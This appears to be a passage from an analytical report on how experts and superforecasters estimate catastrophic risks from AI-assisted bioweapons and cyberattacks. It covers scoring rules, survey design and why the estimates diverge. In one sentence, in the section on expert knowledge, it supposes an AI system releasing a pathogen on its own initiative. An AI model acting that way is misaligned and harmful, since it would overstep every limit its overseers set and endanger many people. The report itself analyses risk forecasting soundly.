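Figures on actual flaws are more ambiguous. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The 2025 total was below 50,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. If that share was constant, the number of exploited flaws about doubled, from less than 700 to about 1,400.

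This fits the NCSC's prediction that AI would increase the volume of attacks but does not confirm it. Criminals can use one flaw in thousands of attacks and another only once, so the number of exploited flaws does not measure attacks or losses. Defenders also use AI to search for flaws, and each one they report adds to the total even if no attacker would have found it. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know which exploited flaws attackers had found or weaponised with AI, and how many they would have managed without it.

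The NCSC's most testable judgement was that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely to 2027". It has not yet been proved right or wrong. In November 2025 an AI developer reported a largely automated intrusion in which people still made the critical decisions.

### Why these results do not score a forecast of catastrophe

In biology, experts underestimated how soon a model would pass a difficult test and overestimated how much models would help people with laboratory work. The model o3 matched the best team of virologists on the test in April 2025 and was available to the trial's participants from June, but the novices did not become competent laboratory workers.

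The 1.5% forecast in the 2025 epidemic study assumed that a model had matched the top virologists. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different sample of forecasters after o3 had matched them, and the median forecast was 0.3%. Their question also included outbreaks that were costly but less deadly, which should, if anything, have raised the estimates.

The trial does not show whether 0.3% is right, either. Unlike a test of an AI model's knowledge, it gives evidence about people's success at particular tasks, but that is only one input to Righetti's model of an attack. His AI scenario assumes that science graduates' success in the laboratory rises by ten percentage points. The trial's results are consistent with a change of anywhere from about −10 to +7 points, so the AI models of mid-2025 probably did not raise success that much, even with a simpler virus. Even if a trial did find a ten-point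 rise, the number of would-be attackers would still be unknown.

A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the trial but right about the epidemic, for example by overestimating novices' skill and underestimating how many people would misuse it. Parry and colleagues checked whether the two forecasts were connected by looking at the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median forecast for the epidemic was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 forecasters. That difference is small relative to the spread across the full group, where the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

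#### What a quiet year shows

Very different forecasts of a rare catastrophe can all look accurate after a year in which it doesn't happen. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose Ann puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and Ben puts it at 1.5%. After a year without an epidemic, Ann scores 0.000009 and Ben scores 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, although Ben's estimate of the risk was five times Ann's.

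One can also compare how well each forecast predicted the quiet years. Ann gave a quiet year a 99.7% chance and Ben gave it 98.5%, so *n* quiet years in a row favour Ann by a factor of

(0.997 ÷ 0.985)ⁿ.

After ten years without an epidemic, the factor is 1.13. An observer who initially thought Ann and Ben equally likely to be right would now give Ann a 53% chance of being right. Reaching 95% would take about 243 years without an epidemic. If a single epidemic occurred, the same observer would put the odds at five to one for Ben, because he had given it five times the probability, and Ann would still have a one-in-six chance of being right.

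Testing these forecasts over many years would also require conditions to stay the same. The forecasts are for 2028, and by 2038 the models, safeguards and DNA suppliers will all have changed, so each year tests a slightly different probability. Conditional forecasts are even harder to score, because they can't be scored if their condition is never met.

Forecasters can build a record faster on questions that are settled often, such as the results of repeated trials, the dates when models pass tests and the number of people arrested for seeking dangerous pathogens. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions of this kind. But someone can be reliable when giving a 30% chance and still be wrong by a factor of ten when giving 0.3%. Detecting that error would take roughly 1,000 independent events that the forecaster had rated at 0.3%. About three would happen if the forecasts were accurate,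 and about thirty if the true chance were ten times higher. There are far too few separate questions about engineered epidemics to run such a test.

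## Why the estimates differ

The Delphi panel's mean estimate was a 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks by late 2030. In the epidemic study, the median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year. Much of the gap between the two figures is unrelated to disagreement about AI.

### One comparison, step by step

The two figures cover different lengths of time. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

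| Estimate | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks | 4.6% | 21% |
| Epidemic study, baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Epidemic study, if a model matches top virologists | 1.5% | 7.3% |

The conversion reduces the gap from a factor of 70 to a factor of 14, or to about three using the conditional forecast. It is rough because it assumes a constant risk, which is unlikely. Delphi experts who expect AI to keep improving may have assigned most of their 21% to 2029 and 2030, while the epidemic study asked only about 2028.

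Even over the same period, the estimates are for different harms. The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in costs or comparable intangible harm, while the epidemic study's threshold was 100,000 deaths. The Delphi threshold for deaths is ten times higher, but an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would probably cost more than $100 billion, so it could still count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study.

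Some Delphi experts thought ordinary cybercrime already reached the financial threshold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses over five years would total about $105 billion, which would just pass the threshold if AI caused nearly all of them.

The two questions also covered different causes of harm. The Delphi item counted only harm that involved AI, while the epidemic question included laboratory accidents and attacks carried out without AI. If a forecaster gave 0.3% mainly because of laboratory leaks, most of that risk would not count toward the Delphi estimate.

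The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figure. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would have given catastrophe 20%. The panel as a whole did not spread its points evenly, since its mean severity for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49 out of 5 and an even spread gives 3. Still, people may be reluctant to give any level almost no points. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The experts may have meant this, but a format that makes very small probabilities awkward to express would be expected to produce the same result.

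The format of a question can greatly change the answers. In a survey of the public connected with an earlier forecasting tournament, people who gave odds (such as "1 in 10,000") put the risk of human extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. When a reader raised this result in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but even an effect a hundred thousand times smaller would change estimates tenfold, enough to account for most of the gap between 1.5% and 21%.

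### Mean, median or geometric mean

The Delphi figure is a mean and the epidemic figures are medians. Suppose five experts put a yearly risk at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The table shows three ways of summarising their answers, and how each summary changes if the most or least worried expert gives a more extreme answer.

| | Original answers | Highest answer is 50% | Lowest answer is 0.00005% |
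|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2.3% | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.27% | 0.38% | 0.11% |

An official who considers each of the five estimates equally likely to be correct should adopt their mean, 2.3%. One person's estimate accounts for 88% of that figure. Before relying on it, the official would want to know whether that person has seen something the others haven't or has misread the question.

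The median describes opinion within the group well, and it is safer when some answers probably contain mistakes. However, it would stay at 0.3% even if the two most worried experts both said 90%, so it can hide the views of a well-informed minority.

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together. It treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%, which makes sense if experts are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. However, it is sensitive to very low answers. An expert who writes 0.00005% loosely to mean "practically never" more than halves the result, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

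Real answers are about as spread out as these invented ones. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak was 0.3%, and a quarter of forecasters said 1% or more. That quarter adds at least 0.25 percentage points to the mean, and the next-highest quarter adds at least 0.075, so the mean must be above the median however low the other answers were. Comparing a Delphi mean with a median epidemic forecast therefore probably exaggerates the disagreement. Calculating the median from the Delphi team's published data would show by how much.

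### Experts and superforecasters

Some of the disagreement is real, and the best-known example is the gap between domain experts and superforecasters. The main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts and superforecasters first discussed their forecasts separately. The organisers then merged the groups, let participants debate and revise their forecasts again, and offered money for persuading others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes.

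The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The table compares median answers from both projects.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (LEAP) | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
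| Any cause kills 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 (XPT) | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Any cause makes humanity extinct by 2100 (XPT) | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| A pathogen makes humanity extinct by 2100 (XPT) | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |

The ratio grows as the outcome becomes more extreme. The surveys took place four years apart with different people, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does show that superforecasters aren't sceptical about everything. In LEAP they were slightly more worried than the experts, and in the epidemic study the two groups gave similar answers. However, the high LEAP figures are weak evidence about weapons, because forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They considered deliberate weaponization of AI a less likely source of harm.

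#### Worried people may be more likely to take part

About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that focuses heavily on threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on such threats. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, warns that the XPT's biological specialists are unlikely to be representative of their field. The XPT had only 14 of them, including eight graduate students, and seven answered the final survey. The 1.01% in the table is the median of those seven answers.

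Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Knowledge of machine learning cannot explain the high estimates for nuclear war, but a general outlook can explain all three, whether that outlook is a tendency to worry or a considered view that societies recover badly from shocks.

The gap nearly vanished in the epidemic study, which included many laboratory biologists, and this gives the explanation some support. But the outcome its participants assessed was also much less extreme, which could have narrowed the gap by itself.

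#### Superforecasters may be better calibrated

Superforecasters are named for their accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. If that skill carries over to rare catastrophes, their lower risk estimates deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* partly tested this by scoring the 38 of 172 XPT questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. People who did well on these questions were also as worried about the long-run risks as people who did badly.

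The test was undemanding. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a simple rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster. People score well on such questions by giving low probabilities, so the results cannot show whether their probabilities were too low.

Two findings point the other way. The XPT participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, but that skill reflects an understanding of other people, which is only indirectly related to understanding pathogens. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates in the Active Site laboratory trial. This evidence is directly relevant, but it comes from a single trial.

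#### Experts may know something that superforecasters don't

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts predicted how well AI would do on three benchmarks and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by much more.

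LEAP's forecasts suggest how much such a mistake could change an estimate of catastrophe. The median expert puts the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Ignoring the possibilities in between, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 10% chance would arrive at 2.8% (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%), and one who gives it a 50% chance would arrive at 6%. Different expectations about progress can therefore double an estimate. But if forecasters agree about what each kind of progress would lead to, those expectations can't multiply it by more than five, so they can't explain an 84-fold gap on their own.

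Superior knowledge looks like a less convincing explanation for the difference on pathogens. XPT participants also gave estimates for particular routes to a biological disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons by states or other groups. Experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers, although knowledge of biology ought to matter most on these questions. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. Or the experts may have been thinking of routes that the tournament left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own initiative.

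Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If one side had simply lacked information, discussion should have helped. The format may partly explain why it didn't. Former participants complained online about hurried notes, slow replies and anonymous teammates, and one commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

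Selection is the best-supported explanation for the very high expert estimates of extinction from pathogens, because so few specialists answered and they came from such a particular community. Differences in knowledge of AI probably explain some of the gap on AI risks. There is less evidence so far that superforecasters are better calibrated about catastrophes, and more scores on short-run forecasts will add little.

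### Experts who share their evidence

Experts who agree may be relying on the same evidence, so their opinions are not necessarily separate pieces of evidence. Ten doctors who recommend a drug after reading the same clinical trial may all be right, but their recommendations are based on only one trial.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent experts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

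where *n* is the number of experts and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and 84 experts count as 84. If *ρ* is 0.2, an invented but modest figure, averaging the answers of 84 experts is only as good as averaging those of 4.8 independent ones. Raising the number to 272 brings the figure to 4.9, and no panel of any size could get past five. The published interval around the Delphi panel's 21% leaves out this shared error.

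The errors are probably related, because one virology test has shaped much of the discussion about AI and biology. The epidemic study's best-known forecast is conditional on results from that test, and similar statements in the International AI Safety Report and the 2026 letter on DNA screening appear to be based on it. If good answers on the test turn out to be weak evidence of ability in real laboratory work, all three sources become less persuasive.

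The same people were also involved in several of these studies. Four of the eleven people who wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, took part in the Delphi study as experts and are named as its co-authors. One of them, Malcolm Murray, also led SaferAI's pilot on malicious software. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the epidemic study, the survey about the Active Site trial, the XPT and LEAP, and advised on the IST survey. There are few superforecasters, so some have probably answered several of these questionnaires.

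Five studies with similar results may offer little more support than two when they rely on the same evidence. Agreement is stronger support when it comes from people who started from different evidence, such as a weapons inspector who has seen failed programmes and an engineer who has tested the newest models.

### Reasons that nobody can check

The widest gap between estimates in the XPT is also the hardest for outsiders to investigate. The organisers feared that debating how a pathogen might kill most of humanity would produce dangerous ideas. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they therefore kept that question out of the main tournament and asked it only in surveys before and after, where participants gave no written reasons and could not discuss their answers.

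This was a responsible decision, but it meant that participants could not correct each other's mistakes or learn from each other's good arguments, which is how disagreements are usually resolved. An expert's estimate might be 84 times higher because the expert knew of a real vulnerability, misread "extinction" or felt a general sense of dread, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

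Classified evidence can also make estimates differ. Officials who have seen it may be right to be more or less worried than everyone else. Outside experts who trust those officials then adjust their own estimates, and a later survey counts these as separate opinions. A single secret briefing can therefore influence many survey responses, and readers of the survey can't trace them back to it.

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which would give different audiences different amounts of detail. The public might see a model's structure and overall result, while cleared reviewers would see every number and the reasons for it. This would at least let someone other than the original experts look for errors. It would work best if the reviewers published how far they agreed, since otherwise the public would have to trust the reviewers as well as the experts.

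### Remedies and the evidence for them

Estimates vary greatly with the harm threshold. In LEAP, the same panel of experts gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only a 5% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity by then, even with rapid progress. The Delphi study proposes a separate study to agree on a scale of severity. It also warns against comparing its results directly with the XPT's, because the XPT defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study set the threshold at one million.

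Precise wording can also exclude relevant events. LEAP asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because the models were already out, although it was close to what many forecasters must have had in mind. Organisers can reduce such problems by asking about two or three neighbouring thresholds.

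XPT teams wrote down their arguments on the less sensitive questions, and these notes show disagreements that aren't visible in the forecasts alone. Some forecasters estimated the risk of biological attacks by counting only successful ones, which for most of the questions gave a historical rate of zero. Others wanted to include attempts, or cases in which someone would have used a weapon if they could have got one. Readers can judge these arguments for themselves, which they can't do with only a percentage. The XPT participants' forecasts did not converge despite the written reasons. Forecasts did converge in the second survey by Parry and colleagues, perhaps because the forecasters had new data as well as new arguments.

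Organisers can ask experts calibration questions, whose answers will soon be known, and give more weight to those who answer well. The XPT's results are discouraging, since short-run accuracy was unrelated to views about long-run risk. Questions closer to the subject may work better. The 15 people who best predicted the Active Site results had a median outbreak forecast of 0.10% after learning those results, half the median for everyone who answered the second survey. That difference is small compared with the spread of the forecasts.

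Combining people's forecasts clearly helps with ordinary questions. In the XPT, the median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, although no better than extending the current trend. Experts and superforecasters also reached similar medians when they reviewed Righetti's model, where they could argue about particular inputs. But the overall median of a mixed panel can depend on which group is larger. If 60 superforecasters say 1% and 40 experts say 6%, the median is 1%, but it rises to 6% if there are 40 superforecasters and 60 experts. Organisers should therefore publish each group's answers separately.

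Relatedly, Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them. Weather forecasters do this successfully, but they can check their models against the weather every day, which nobody can do with models of catastrophic attacks.

A single survey goes out of date quickly, and comparing it with a later survey of different people mixes up changes of mind with changes in who answered. LEAP tries to avoid this by repeatedly surveying a standing panel. The main difficulty is keeping participants. Half of the XPT's 14 biological specialists did not complete its final survey, while Parry and colleagues kept 65 of 77 forecasters over three months. If the most worried or least worried people leave first, the median will move even though nobody has changed their mind, so organisers need to compare the answers of those who stayed with the earlier answers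 of those who left.

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The institute asked them to work together to find the questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most.

For biological weapons, forecasters have said that a fivefold rise in novices' success would roughly double their estimates of outbreak risk. Repeating the Active Site trial would let anyone check whether the forecasters revise their estimates as much as they said they would.
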